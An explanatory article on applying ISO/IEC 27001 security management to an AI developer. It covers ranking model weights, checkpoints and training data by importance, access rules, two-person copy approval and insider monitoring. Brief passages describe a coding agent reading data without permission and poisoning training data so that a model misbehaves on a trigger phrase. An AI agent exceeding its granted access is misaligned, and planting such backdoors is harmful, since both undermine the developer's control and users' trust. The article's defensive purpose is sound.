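# Information security management systems for AI: access control by asset importance and secure storage of model weights and training data

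## What an information security management system is and what an AI developer has to protect

An information security management system (ISMS) is the set of policies, risk assessments, controls and reviews by which an organisation protects its information. Organisations usually build one to ISO/IEC 27001, a standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish jointly. Many companies that develop AI now describe their security in its terms. The Japanese AI company ABEJA did so in November 2025, when it filled in the Hiroshima reporting framework, a voluntary questionnaire that the OECD runs for the G7. One question concerned the protection of model weights (the learned numbers that make a trained model work), datasets, algorithms and servers. ABEJA's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025)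 states in two sentences that the company manages access "according to the importance of information assets" and keeps data on highly secure cloud servers.

To do what those two sentences describe, a company has to list its assets, rank them by importance, decide who may access each rank, enforce those decisions and notice when enforcement fails. "Highly secure" has no definite meaning until the company names the attackers it is defending against. ABEJA also calls its security posture "ISMS-compliant", which is more definite because ISO/IEC 27001 lays out the steps.

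### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, the final draft of the overview standard ISO/IEC 27000, defines information security as the preservation of three properties of information. ISO (2026) published the finished edition in July 2026.

Confidentiality means that information does not reach "unauthorized individuals, entities, or processes". An outsider breaches it by logging in with an engineer's stolen password and copying the model weights. "Processes" includes programs, so a coding agent that reads a dataset without permission also breaches confidentiality.

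Integrity is the "property of accuracy and completeness". ISO's everyday example of losing it is a staff member accidentally deleting a row in a file. In AI, the loss can be deliberate and hard to detect. For example, someone can add doctored documents to a training set so that the model learns to misbehave when it encounters a certain phrase. This compromises the integrity of the data even though nothing has leaked.

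Availability means that authorised people and programs can access and use information when they need it. A developer loses availability if storage fails during a training run and there is no other copy of the latest checkpoint, the saved state from which the run could resume. Availability can conflict with confidentiality, because keeping a spare checkpoint at another site protects against its loss but also creates another place from which it could be stolen.

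### The cycle in ISO/IEC 27001

ISO (2022) sets out the requirements for an information security management system (ISMS) in clauses 4 to 10 of the standard's third edition, which is still current, with a 2024 amendment on climate action. An organisation that claims conformity may not leave out any of those clauses, as the abstract of IEC (2022) also states. Most steps use the result of an earlier one, so it is natural to follow the clauses in order, although this is not required. An imaginary developer that trains one large language model on rented cloud machines and sells access to it will serve as an example.

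The developer first defines and documents the scope of the system. It takes into account its own circumstances, the requirements of interested parties such as customers and regulators, and the points where its activities depend on those of other organisations, in this case the cloud provider. IBM's *What is ISO 27001?* notes that a company may limit the scope for certification to a single business unit or location. But if the developer includes the service it sells and leaves out the research cluster where it trains the model, it can carry out every later step correctly and never examine the checkpoints on that cluster.

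The organisation next assesses its risks. It first sets criteria for how much risk it is willing to accept. It then identifies what could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the information in scope, and names an owner for each risk, meaning a person or body with the accountability and authority to manage it. For each risk, it assesses the potential consequences and the "realistic likelihood", determines a level of risk, compares that level with the criteria and sets priorities. The method must give consistent, valid and comparable results when repeated.

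The standard contains no formula for the level of risk. One common method is to score likelihood and consequence from 1 to 5 and multiply them:

risk level = likelihood × consequence

Suppose the developer gives theft of its weights a likelihood of 2 and a consequence of 5, for a risk level of 10. If it has set its acceptance limit at 8, it has to do something about the risk, but with a limit of 12 it may leave the same risk as it is.

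The next step is risk treatment, in which the organisation chooses what to do about each unacceptable risk and determines the controls it needs. ISO defines a control as any measure that maintains or modifies risk. The organisation bases its controls on its own risks, and can design them itself or take them from any source. Only after choosing them does it compare them with Annex A, the list of reference controls at the back of the standard, to make sure that it has overlooked nothing necessary. Annex A is explicitly not exhaustive, so a developer that wants to cap how much data can leave its training cluster can add that control even if the list doesn't include it.

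The organisation records the outcome in the Statement of Applicability, which lists the necessary controls, the reason for including each, and whether the organisation has implemented it. The document also justifies leaving out any Annex A control that the organisation excludes. It can be valid even if the developer lists encryption of stored weights as necessary but not yet in place. The Statement of Applicability would be the most informative document in the system for an outsider, but companies do not have to publish it. IBM, for example, publishes its certificates but treats its Statements of Applicability as confidential and makes them available on request.

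Treatment ends with a plan. The risk owners approve it and accept the residual risk, which is what remains once the controls are in place. According to ISO, treatment ideally continues until the organisation finds the risk acceptable. This means the company that pays for the controls also employs the people who decide when treatment can stop.

In operation, the organisation carries out the plan and keeps records showing that it did. It controls planned changes, reviews the consequences of unintended ones, and controls relevant external products and services, such as cloud storage. It repeats the risk assessment at planned intervals and when significant changes are planned or have happened. ABEJA says it reviews its security measures at least once a year. For an AI developer, reassessing risk when something significant changes probably matters more than reassessing on a schedule, because a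 new model can be far more valuable than its predecessor and may arrive well within a year.

The organisation also measures how well its controls perform and conducts internal audits at planned intervals. Auditors check whether the ISMS conforms to the organisation's own requirements and to the standard, and whether people actually implement and maintain it. The auditors may be employees, but the organisation has to select them so that the audit is objective and impartial. Top management then reviews the whole system, also at planned intervals. It considers audit results, measurements, the state of the treatment plan, changes in circumstances and feedback from interested parties, and decides what to change.

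Correction deals with what has gone wrong. Suppose an audit finds that a contractor who left in March can still read the storage area that holds the checkpoints. The developer first closes the account, then searches the logs to see whether anybody used it after the contractor left. Next it looks for the cause (perhaps the leavers' list covers only employees), checks for other accounts that should have been closed, removes the cause, and later verifies that the remedy worked. If necessary, it changes the ISMS itself, and the cycle starts again.

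### Annex A and the strength of the controls

Annex A of the 2022 edition contains 93 controls, which ISO sorts into four groups.

| Group | Number of controls | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational | 37 | Keep an inventory of information and its owners; classify information; manage the use of cloud services |
| People | 8 | Check the background of candidates; have staff sign confidentiality agreements |
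| Physical | 14 | Control entry to secure areas; manage storage media from purchase to disposal |
| Technological | 34 | Restrict privileged access; prevent data leakage; keep logs; set rules for cryptography |

IBM counts 11 of the 93 controls as new in 2022. Two of these, on cloud services and data leakage prevention, apply directly to model weights.

Most of the controls are a single sentence long and leave much for the organisation to decide. The control on cryptography requires the organisation to define and implement rules for using cryptography effectively, including key management, but it does not specify an algorithm or key length, or require anything in particular to be encrypted. The control on access requires the organisation to restrict access according to its own access control policy, so it is only as strict as that policy. ISO's introduction to the standard describes the document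 as a means to assess whether an organisation can meet "the organization's own information security requirements".

A standard written this way can serve both a dental practice and a cloud provider, whereas measures strong enough for the cloud provider would be absurd for the dental practice. A duty to reassess also stays relevant after fixed technical measures would have gone out of date. The organisation's discretion is limited, because it has to use realistic likelihoods, apply its criteria consistently and give a reason for each control it omits. Still, two developers with near-identical models can both follow ISO/IEC 27001 to the letter while one keeps its weights behind hardware that only a handful of people can reach and the other lets its whole research staff download them. The standard requires both to make and record a decision about the risk, but the level of protection depends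 on what they decide.

Deciding whose losses to count is difficult, and the problem affects AI developers more than most organisations. ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the objectives are the organisation's own. If a thief uses stolen weights to attack hospital networks, the hospitals suffer first, and the developer may suffer only in its reputation. The assessment can account for such harm through the requirements of interested parties, including legal requirements. But the organisation determines which parties and requirements are relevant, and which of those requirements its ISMS will address. A developer that scores only its own commercial loss may well rate the consequence lower than the public would.

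### What an AI developer has to protect

ISO treats information as an asset when it helps the organisation achieve its objectives, whether the organisation owns it or holds it for somebody else. In an AI company, the main assets are model weights, checkpoints, training data, code, keys and know-how.

Model weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has billions of them. To produce an answer, a computer combines the user's input with these numbers in a long series of multiplications and additions. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on suitable machines. They can also alter it, for instance by training it further until it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

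A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during or after training. Developers save checkpoints regularly so that they don't lose the whole run if hardware fails. One project can leave behind dozens of near-complete models, and a late checkpoint may be almost as useful to a thief as the finished model. Checkpoints from the middle of a run often include the internal state of the training algorithm, which makes it easier to resume training.

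Training data are the texts, images, code, recordings and human ratings from which the model learns. Some of these data are public. Others may be licensed, contain personal details or belong to customers, in which case the developer owes it to others, as well as itself, to protect them. Even data that are not secret need protection against tampering.

The code includes the programs that prepare the data, run the training and serve the finished model to users. Keys and passwords are tiny by comparison but valuable for what they open, since a thief with the right key does not need to defeat the encryption on the weights. Research know-how is the least tangible item and covers which methods worked, which settings the team chose and which expensive experiments failed. Much of it is in people's heads, so storage controls do little to protect it when a researcher changes employer. ISO still counts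 knowledge as a form of information that needs protection, even when people pass it on only by word of mouth.

Weights stand out from the other assets because they hold so much value in so little space. A developer may need months of computing time to train a model, and must also pay for data and staff, but the result is one file or a small set of files. A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single consumer drive. Other trade secrets are just as easy to copy, but they are seldom so complete. A rival who steals a bank's source code would still have to build the rest of the bank, whereas a thief with the weights and enough computing power has a working model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives model weight security its own section in a report on the catastrophic risks of its systems.

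Theft by copying also leaves the original in place. The model keeps serving customers, and the developer learns of the theft only if it shows up in logs or monitoring. Even then, the developer has no good remedy. It can change a stolen password or replace a stolen key, but it cannot recall or disable a file on a stranger's machine. A court order may help against a competitor within the court's jurisdiction, but is unlikely to help against a foreign intelligence service. The stolen model loses commercial value as better ones appear, but it keeps all its abilities. Correction, the last step of the ISMS cycle, can therefore stop the next theft but do very little about one that has already happened, so the developer has to rely mostly on controls that act before a copy leaves its systems.

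An AI developer can lose part of the value of its model weights even if nobody steals the file. In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA warned that six China-based firms had extracted capabilities from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models through large-scale distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, so it requires only the ability to query the target model, which the ordinary service provides.

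Some developers, however, publish their weights. ABEJA releases its advanced AI on a public repository. When anyone may download a model, keeping the released weights confidential is no longer an aim, but protecting their integrity still is, because users need to know that the file they download is the one the company released. The same kind of asset can therefore rank high at one company and low at another, or high on one of the three properties and low on the others.

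## Listing AI assets and ranking them by importance

ISO/IEC 27001 does not rank model weights, training data and code by importance, so each developer has to produce its own ranking. Clause 6.1.2 covers risk assessment, and three Annex A controls cover the inventory of assets (A.5.9), their classification (A.5.12) and their labeling (A.5.13). A companion standard, ISO/IEC 27002, gives non-binding guidance on how to carry out the controls.

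### From an inventory to a label

Control A.5.9 requires the organisation to develop and maintain an inventory of information and associated assets, including their owners. ISO allows this inventory, the asset register, to be split into separate inventories for data, hardware, software and staff competence, provided they are accurate, up to date and consistent with each other.

One template is the *リスク分析シート* ("risk analysis sheet", 2024), which Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) wrote for smaller companies. Its columns include the name of each asset, who may use it, which department manages it, where it is stored, whether it contains personal data and how long to keep it. IPA suggests that staff find assets by thinking of the data they see on their screens every day and asking where those data are stored. It also suggests that they write everything down before judging any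 of it unimportant, because people in different positions judge importance differently. An AI developer can list its assets by following its data from the supplier through cleaning, training and testing to the finished service, and noting every place where a program saves a file.

When a training run saves a checkpoint every few hours, recording each one by hand is impractical. ISO acknowledges that documenting every short-lived asset is not feasible, and suggests updating the inventory automatically whenever an asset is installed, changed or removed. The program that saves a checkpoint can therefore also add it to the inventory.

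A company can also start its risk assessment from events. ANSI, the US standards institute, notes that the 2022 edition of the risk management guidance ISO/IEC 27005 contrasts this with starting from assets. The company might begin with "a competitor obtains our model" and work back through the ways it could happen. It would still need an asset register to control access, because it grants people access to particular files and systems.

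Each asset needs an owner, either a person or a group. ISO recommends naming the owner when the company creates or receives the asset, and naming a new one when the owner leaves or changes jobs. Owners can delegate daily work but remain accountable for it. They have to make sure the classification is right and access restrictions match it. Clause 6.1.2 also requires a risk owner, who may be someone else. For example, the head of training might own the checkpoints while the chief executive owns the risk that a foreign state steals them.

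The company then scores the harm as part of the risk assessment under clause 6.1.2. A.5.12 requires it to classify information by its needs for confidentiality, integrity and availability and by the requirements of interested parties. ISO illustrates this with four levels of harm from disclosure, from no harm to a threat to the organisation's survival. Each level can serve as a classification tier with one set of handling rules, so the company does not have to design controls separately for every asset.

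Under A.5.13, the company also needs labelling procedures. For digital files, ISO recommends metadata, descriptive information that programs can read. A storage system could then block the copying of a file labelled "critical" to a laptop. ISO acknowledges that labels also make valuable assets easier for an intruder to identify.

Finally, the owner reviews the tier periodically, in addition to the reassessment that clause 8.2 requires for significant changes.

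### An example register

Suppose the imaginary developer from the previous section has 200 employees and has just trained an unreleased language model with 70 billion parameters, or individual weights. The developer gives each asset three scores, for the harm that its disclosure, alteration and loss would cause, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (a threat to the company's survival or severe harm to outsiders). All the scores below are invented. The highest score determines the asset's tier: 5 is critical, 4 is high, 3 is moderate, and 1 or 2 is low.

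| Asset | Owner | Disclosure | Alteration | Loss | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Head of research | 5 | 5 | 4 | Critical |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Head of training | 5 | 3 | 2 | Critical |
| Fine-tuned adapter | Head of products | 3 | 3 | 2 | Moderate |
| Licensed corpus | Head of data | 4 | 4 | 2 | High |
| Dataset with personal data | Privacy officer | 4 | 3 | 2 | High |
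| Hidden test set | Head of evaluation | 3 | 3 | 2 | Moderate |
| Training code | Head of engineering | 4 | 4 | 3 | High |
| Signing keys | Head of security | 5 | 3 | 3 | Critical |

The final weights score 4 for loss because the team could rebuild them from a late checkpoint in a few weeks. The checkpoints score 5 for disclosure because of the latest ones. IPA recommends grouping only items of the same importance and handling. Early checkpoints are far less capable, so the developer could give them a separate row and a lower tier.

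The adapter is a small file of extra weights that adjusts the model to one task, here finding security flaws in customers' code. It does not work without the model, so on its own it scores only 3. The corpus contains texts licensed from publishers, who would object to a leak but could supply another copy. The hidden test set contains questions that the developer keeps out of the training data. If they leak, a later model may learn the answers and its test results will mean little, but the developer can write new questions.

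The personal data are conversations with customers. The developer gives them a 4 for disclosure because it expects a leak to be costly but survivable. IPA would give them its top score whatever the cost to the company, because Japanese law requires companies to protect personal information. The same dataset can be placed in different tiers by two companies with reasonable schemes. ISO therefore advises organisations that exchange information to agree on how to interpret each other's levels.

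The signing keys are secret numbers the developer uses to sign the files it distributes, so that users can check where a file came from. Someone who stole the keys could pass off altered software or weights as genuine.

### Highest score or impact times likelihood

Taking the highest score resembles the "high water mark" in *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) better known as FIPS 199. It rates the potential impact of a breach as low, moderate or high, separately for confidentiality, integrity and availability. For each of these properties, a system gets the highest rating of any type of information it holds. A companion standard, FIPS 200, then uses the highest of the three ratings to classify the whole system.

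The imaginary developer can use the same method for a storage area that holds both checkpoints (5, 3, 2) and training code (4, 4, 3). The storage area scores 5, 4, 3, so it needs stronger protection against alteration than the checkpoints alone would need, and stronger protection against disclosure than the code alone would need.

Ranking each asset by its highest score prevents low scores on two properties from offsetting a high score on the third. An average would hide the difference between the signing keys and the training code, which both average 3.67 although only the keys have a score of 5. NIST also requires agencies to protect key-management information as strongly as the most sensitive user data on the system, which supports a high tier for keys.

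The other common rule is to multiply impact by likelihood, as in the risk formula in the previous section. The developer multiplies each asset's highest harm score by a score from 1 to 5 for how likely that harm is.

| Asset | Highest harm | Likelihood | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate checkpoints | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Training code | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Hidden test set | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Final weights | 5 | 2 | 10 |
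| Fine-tuned adapter | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Licensed corpus | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Dataset with personal data | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Signing keys | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The signing keys drop from the top tier to last place. They have a likelihood of 1 because the developer keeps them in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without releasing them. The hidden test set rises above the final weights because staff can easily paste a few questions into a chat or a shared document.

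Both rankings are useful, but for different decisions. The risk level shows where the developer should spend its next month of security work, and the keys need little of it. Setting access rules by risk level would be a mistake, because the keys are at low risk only because of the module. If somebody treated them as unimportant and moved them to an ordinary server, the likelihood might rise to 4 and the risk level to 20. Likelihood is also the less reliable of the two inputs, since a developer whose weights have never been stolen has little to base an estimate on.

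IPA uses the two rules one after the other, on scales from 1 to 3. Importance is the highest of the three harm scores, and then:

risk = importance × likelihood of damage

likelihood of damage = threat ÷ (4 − vulnerability), rounded up

One of its examples is a stolen laptop holding the personal data of more than 1,000 customers. Importance is 3 and threat is 2. If the data are unencrypted, vulnerability is 3, so the likelihood is 2 ÷ 1 = 2 and the risk is 6, which counts as large. Encryption lowers vulnerability to 1. The likelihood is then 2 ÷ 3, which rounds up to 1, and the risk falls to 3, which counts as small. Importance stays at 3, so staff still have to handle the encrypted data as information of the highest importance.

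### Compressed copies and merged adapters

The developer's model takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Engineers often compress a model by storing each weight less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run and usually reduces its quality only slightly. At four bits per weight, the file shrinks to 35 gigabytes. The compressed model is a new file, probably with a new name and format, and it has no label unless the compression program adds one. An engineer who made it for a quick test may not think of it as the company's most valuable asset.

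The adapter can cause a similar problem. To make the service faster, an engineer can merge the adapter into the main weights and save the result in the adapter's folder. The folder then contains the complete model but is still labelled "moderate".

ISO recommends protecting temporary and permanent copies to a level consistent with the original, and having systems add metadata when they process information. The developer could follow this advice by giving every output the label of the most important file that went into it, but this works only if owners can quickly lower the tier of harmless outputs. Test results, charts and the answers that customers receive all come from the weights in some sense, and most of them aren't critical. If they all keep the top label, staff will probably start to ignore it, and ISO warns that over-classification leads to unnecessary controls and expense. Inheritance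 can also raise the tier of the weights themselves, since they may contain personal data that the model memorised in training.

### Dangerous capabilities discovered after classification

Suppose that three months after classifying the adapter, the developer tests it more thoroughly and finds that the model with the adapter can write working attacks on the flaws it finds. The file hasn't changed, but its disclosure score should rise from 3 to 5 because a leak would do far more harm than the developer first thought. Theft of the final weights would also be more dangerous, because a thief could train a similar adapter. But their disclosure score is already 5, the top of the scale, on commercial grounds. The developer has to add a higher tier or record the reason for the score, since protection designed to stop a competitor may not stop a foreign intelligence service.

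*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the US research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), notes that techniques applied after training can greatly increase a model's capabilities without the expense of retraining it. A new technique can appear long after training and might change the importance of every checkpoint in the register on the same day.

Clause 8.2 should lead to a reassessment here, but ISO does not define a "significant change", and someone could argue that only the company's knowledge of the asset has changed. A developer can remove the doubt by stating in its policy that certain test results require an immediate review. It also has to decide how to treat an untested model. IPA advises companies that find it hard to keep importance scores current to enter the highest value the asset will reach. For a developer, that would mean keeping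 each new model in the top tier until testing is complete, which would slow down the researchers who need to work with it.

### Publishing the weights

If the developer publishes the final weights, the disclosure score falls to 1. The loss score falls to perhaps 2, since other people now hold copies. The alteration score stays at 5, because a doctored file on the download page could reach every new user. In a similar example, NIST rates public information on a web server "not applicable" for confidentiality and moderate for integrity and availability.

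Under the highest-score rule, the published weights are still critical. If the handling rules for that tier consist mainly of secrecy measures, staff who follow the label will apply the wrong controls. The developer can avoid this by putting all three scores in the label along with the tier. Simple schemes often leave out two of the scores. For instance, version 4.0 of IPA's guideline for smaller companies gives an example that sorts information into three classes by the harm a leak would do and by legal or contractual duties to protect the information. The example does not rate alteration or loss separately, so published weights would probably fall into the lowest class.

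Publication also changes the scores of other assets. The signing keys matter more, because strangers rely on them to check their downloads. Late checkpoints lose most of their commercial value, but one saved before the developer trained the model to refuse dangerous requests may still need to stay secret. The licensed corpus and the personal data keep their scores. The developer should make these changes on the day of release and not earlier, because a leak a week before would still give competitors the model before the company had decided to share it or finished testing it.

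### Know-how that cannot be isolated in one file

The register has no row yet for what the developer's researchers have learned. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this an algorithmic insight, meaning a new technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. Examples include a better way to clean data, a change to the model's architecture or a trick that makes the finished model cheaper to run. Such improvements are very valuable. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models.

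Stolen weights give a thief a working model, whereas a stolen insight is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. That person can, however, use the insight in every later model.

The same insight may exist in code, a design document, chat messages and the memories of 30 people. IPA's sample register lists the same staff list twice, once on an office computer and once on paper, because the risks differ. For a training method, the developer would need a row for each system and document that contains it, and a record of who knows it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest considering how complex an insight is, who needs access to it, where it is recorded and whether outsiders could infer it from the product. They also consider how widely it applies and how long it will stay valuable. They found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it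 is to protect; for example, some of the most important ideas in AI are short enough to leak in a conversation at a party.

The RAND researchers identified 44 ways to steal insights, most taken from RAND's earlier work on model weights. Six are new, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder and drawing information out of staff in conversation. The researchers then defined five insight security levels (ISLs), each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the last. Because insights can't be locked in one place, the levels rely on compartments, which limit how much any one person or system can reveal.

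| Level | Attacker | How the organisation separates insights |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | No compartments |
| ISL2 | Professional opportunists | Teams share sensitive work only with people who need it, mainly by custom |
| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Named compartments with access lists that software enforces |
| ISL4 | Leading state-backed groups in standard operations | Separate encryption keys for each compartment |
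| ISL5 | The most capable states in top-priority operations | Separate facilities, staff and suppliers for the most sensitive compartments |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with a researcher who selects training data and wants to know how another team's secret training recipe depends on that data. At ISL1 she opens the other team's repository and reads the whole recipe. At ISL2 her manager asks for a summary. At ISL3 a member of the other team writes a version without the actual techniques and sends it through a logged channel, and the monitoring system raises an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged anything. At ISL5 she doesn't know who works on the recipe, and she receives the summary on a storage device that two people handle together.

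The levels are informed estimates of what would stop each attacker, based largely on the judgement of 20 experts and supplemented by published cases. The experts largely agreed on the two lowest levels and on the danger from insiders. They disagreed about costly physical measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms. Most participants with an intelligence background considered these essential, but some from conventional cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave it to each organisation to decide which insights deserve protection, and accept that it may reasonably choose a lower level for them than for its weights.

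## Matching access rights to an asset's importance

Once the developer has ranked its assets, control A.5.15 requires it to set rules for who may access them. A critical file should be harder to access than a moderate one. The usual starting point is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its task needs. ISO expresses this as "Everything is generally forbidden unless expressly permitted". To apply it, the imaginary developer with 200 employees first has to decide what "access to the weights" means, because people can use a model in several ways.

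### Querying a model, running a job and copying the file

A user with query access can send text to a model and receive answers, while the weights stay on the server. The user can still misuse the model's dangerous abilities or train another model on its answers, which is called distillation.

Permission to run a job lets a researcher start a program on the machines that hold the weights. Researchers need this to train the model further, or to record the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. The program reads the weights, but the researcher receives only the program's output.

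Anyone who can read the weight file can in practice copy it, because a program that can read every byte can also write every byte somewhere else. A "read-only" setting therefore protects the integrity of the weights but not their confidentiality.

A researcher who may run any program and send its output anywhere can copy the weights by submitting a job that outputs the weight file. To let researchers run jobs without letting them copy the weights, the developer has to review the programs, restrict where their output goes and limit its size. RAND's list of controls for model weights includes restricting access by role and privilege, and storing weights on secure servers instead of local devices.

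### One request from start to finish

Suppose Mika, a researcher, wants to find out why the unreleased model refuses some harmless questions. She can already query it, but she needs to record its internal numbers, so she requests permission to run jobs on the final weights for two weeks.

The company checked Mika's documents before it opened her account. Control A.5.16 covers identity management, and ISO recommends linking each identity to a single person, who is then accountable for what is done with it. Mika starts by logging in with a password and a small hardware device, in line with the controls on authentication (A.5.17 and A.8.5). A thief with only the password can't log in, but could phone the help desk, pretend to be Mika and ask for a new device. ISO therefore recommends verifying a user's identity before issuing replacement credentials.

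The access system then looks up what Mika may do (A.5.15 and A.8.3). Under role-based access control, the company attaches permissions to roles such as "researcher" and assigns people to those roles. ISO considers access requests and reviews easier to manage by role than by individual permission. But the number of roles grows quickly when access also depends on project and location. With five types of job, four projects and two locations, the company may need 5 × 4 × 2 = 40 roles.

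Attribute-based access control avoids this by evaluating a rule each time somebody asks for access, using facts about the person, the asset and the circumstances. A rule for jobs on the final weights might be:

allow if role = researcher AND device = company-managed AND program = reviewed AND approval has not expired

The rule works only if all these facts are accurate. Finding out who has access is also harder, because someone has to evaluate the rule for every employee instead of reading a list of role members. The developer can combine the two methods by using roles for broad permissions and attributes for extra conditions. ISO also mentions discretionary access control, in which people who hold a file can usually share it with whomever they choose. This would be a poor choice for the final weights, since one researcher could pass them to a colleague without the owner knowing.

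Mika's request goes to the head of research, who owns the final weights. Under A.5.18, ISO recommends getting the owner's authorisation and having someone other than the approver implement the access rights. The second step follows from A.5.3, which requires organisations to separate conflicting duties. The owner asks whether an early, less capable checkpoint would be enough. It wouldn't, because the refusals appeared late in training, so the owner lets Mika run jobs on the final weights but not copy them. A second engineer reviews Mika's program, and the developer restricts who can change it afterwards (A.8.4).

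The permission expires after 14 days. If 50 researchers each need such access twice a year, on average about 4 of them (50 × 28 ÷ 365) have it on any day, so a login stolen from one researcher usually won't open the weights. Time limits are also useful for privileged access rights, such as the power to change other people's permissions. A.8.2 requires the organisation to restrict and manage these rights.

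While Mika works, the system records who ran each job, which program and weight file it used, and how much output it produced. Control A.8.15 requires the developer to produce, protect and analyse these logs. The developer has to protect them even from storage administrators, since an administrator who copied the weights could otherwise delete the evidence. Under A.8.16, the developer also monitors its systems for anomalous behaviour, such as a job that produces a thousand times the usual output.

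Every three months, the head of research reviews the list of people with access. ISO recommends regular reviews under A.5.18 but doesn't set an interval. A manager who has to check hundreds of entries will be tempted to approve them all, so it helps if the list is short and shows when each person last used their access.

Six months later, Mika moves to the product team, and her new manager asks for her to have the same access as a colleague. ISO warns that cloning a colleague's account can give someone excessive rights. Excessive rights probably come more often from people keeping their old ones, because nothing stops working when they do. After three moves, Mika could have the permissions of four teams. ISO recommends reviewing a person's rights before any change of job, and adjusting or removing those rights.

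When someone leaves, ISO also advises considering who initiated the departure and the value of the assets the person can access, since disgruntled staff may sabotage systems and others may collect information for later use. The developer closes the person's account, takes back any equipment (A.5.11) and changes shared passwords that the person knew.

### Counting the people who can copy the weights

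Before it introduced these rules, the developer kept its weights in a storage area that all 125 research and engineering staff could read. Six storage administrators could give themselves access, and four former contractors still had working accounts. In total, 135 people could copy the final weights without anyone else's help.

The new permissions depend on the person's role and the asset's tier. The table shows one asset from each of the top three tiers of the example register.

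| Role | People | Final weights (critical) | Training code (high) | Hidden test set (moderate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of research and two deputies | 3 | Query; approve jobs and copies | Read | No access |
| Researchers | 50 | Query; run reviewed jobs for 14 days with approval | Read; propose changes | Obtain scores without seeing questions |
| Evaluation team | 10 | Query; run reviewed jobs | Read | Read and edit |
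| Training engineers | 12 | Query; run reviewed jobs; four may request a copy | Read; propose changes | Obtain scores without seeing questions |
| Serving engineers | 10 | Query; start and stop the service | Read | No access |
| Product engineers | 40 | Query | No access | No access |
| Storage administrators | 6 | Change access rights in pairs | Change access rights alone, with an alert to the owner | Change access rights alone |
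| Security staff | 6 | Read logs | Read logs | Read logs |
| Other staff | 63 | No access | No access | No access |

Nobody can now copy the final weights alone, because copying requires multi-party authorisation, meaning that at least two people have to approve a sensitive action before it can happen. One of four training engineers requests the copy, for example to move the model to a new data centre, and the head of research or one of two deputies approves it. This gives 4 × 3 = 12 possible pairs. Any two of the six storage administrators could also change the access rules together, which adds 15 pairs. Thirteen people can therefore take part in copying the weights, in 27 possible pairs.

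To see how much this could help, suppose each person has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to steal the weights. Among 135 people who can act alone, the chance that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.999¹³⁵, or about 13%. The chance that at least one of the 27 pairs has two willing members is at most 27 × 0.001², or less than 1 in 35,000. The true benefit is smaller, because a dishonest engineer can recruit a colleague or deceive a busy approver. The approver should therefore see exactly which file will go where, and the software should refuse approvals from the person who made the request.

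The count is also correct only if the restrictions on jobs work. If jobs could run any code and send output anywhere, any of the 72 people in the three groups that run jobs could copy the weights without help while they had access. A serving engineer could do the same by replacing the program that loads the model, so changes to that program also need a second reviewer. Another possible gap is an emergency account that skips approval during an outage. The developer can close it by giving each of two people half of the login.

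Anthropic says it protects its models with two-party controls, access validation for each user and multifactor authentication. Small companies may struggle to find enough people to separate every duty. ISO suggests they compensate with monitoring, audit trails and management supervision.

### Insiders and the cost to research

The identity check at the start of Mika's request does little to stop an insider, who has a valid account and perhaps a legitimate reason to use it. Control A.6.1 requires background checks before people join and regularly afterwards, in proportion to the information they will handle and the perceived risk. The developer could check everyone's employment history and look more closely at the 13 people who can take part in copying the weights. These checks can uncover a false CV but can't predict who will later accept a bribe.

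Monitoring can catch some of what screening misses, but false alarms can far outnumber real ones. If a program checks the activity of 200 employees on each of 250 working days a year and wrongly flags 0.1% of those 50,000 checks, it raises about 50 false alarms a year. If one employee steals something on one day that year, at most one of about 51 alarms is real. Security staff who keep investigating innocent colleagues may stop taking alarms seriously.

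Temporary access makes this easier to manage. On an average day, about 26 people can run jobs on the final weights: 10 evaluators, 12 training engineers and about four researchers. If the program monitors only them, it examines 6,500 person-days a year and raises six or seven false alarms, few enough to investigate properly.

In monitoring data, an employee gathering evidence of wrongdoing can look much like a thief. ISO recommends providing, where practicable, a confidential channel for reporting violations of security policy, which may let the employee raise the problem without copying files. It also recommends telling staff what monitoring the company does.

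Researchers have good reasons to object to strict controls. If 50 of them make two requests a year and wait four hours each time, they lose up to 400 hours, or about 0.4% of their combined working time. The larger loss may be experiments that nobody proposes because requesting access is too much trouble. Some of these could be safety research, which often requires access to a model's internal workings. Slow approvals also encourage people to share accounts or keep private copies, so a strict rule can make the weights less secure. ISO acknowledges that stronger and more detailed access rules typically cost more.

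The main argument for strict controls is that the developer can't undo a theft, and the outsiders it may harm gain little from the faster research that looser controls allow. Strict controls also prevent accidents, since fewer people can overwrite or delete a checkpoint.

Fast approval matters much less for copying the file than for running jobs, since few experiments require a researcher to have her own copy. The developer can therefore be very strict about copying without slowing most research. For jobs, it would do better to approve routine programs automatically and have people review only the unusual ones.

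### AI agents and service accounts

AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out its own steps, now do much of the coding at AI developers. Like other programs, they need identities. Developers have traditionally given a program a service account, which belongs to the program instead of a person. The example developer's serving program uses one to load the final weights. Because that program does the same thing every day, the developer can give it a short, fixed list of rights.

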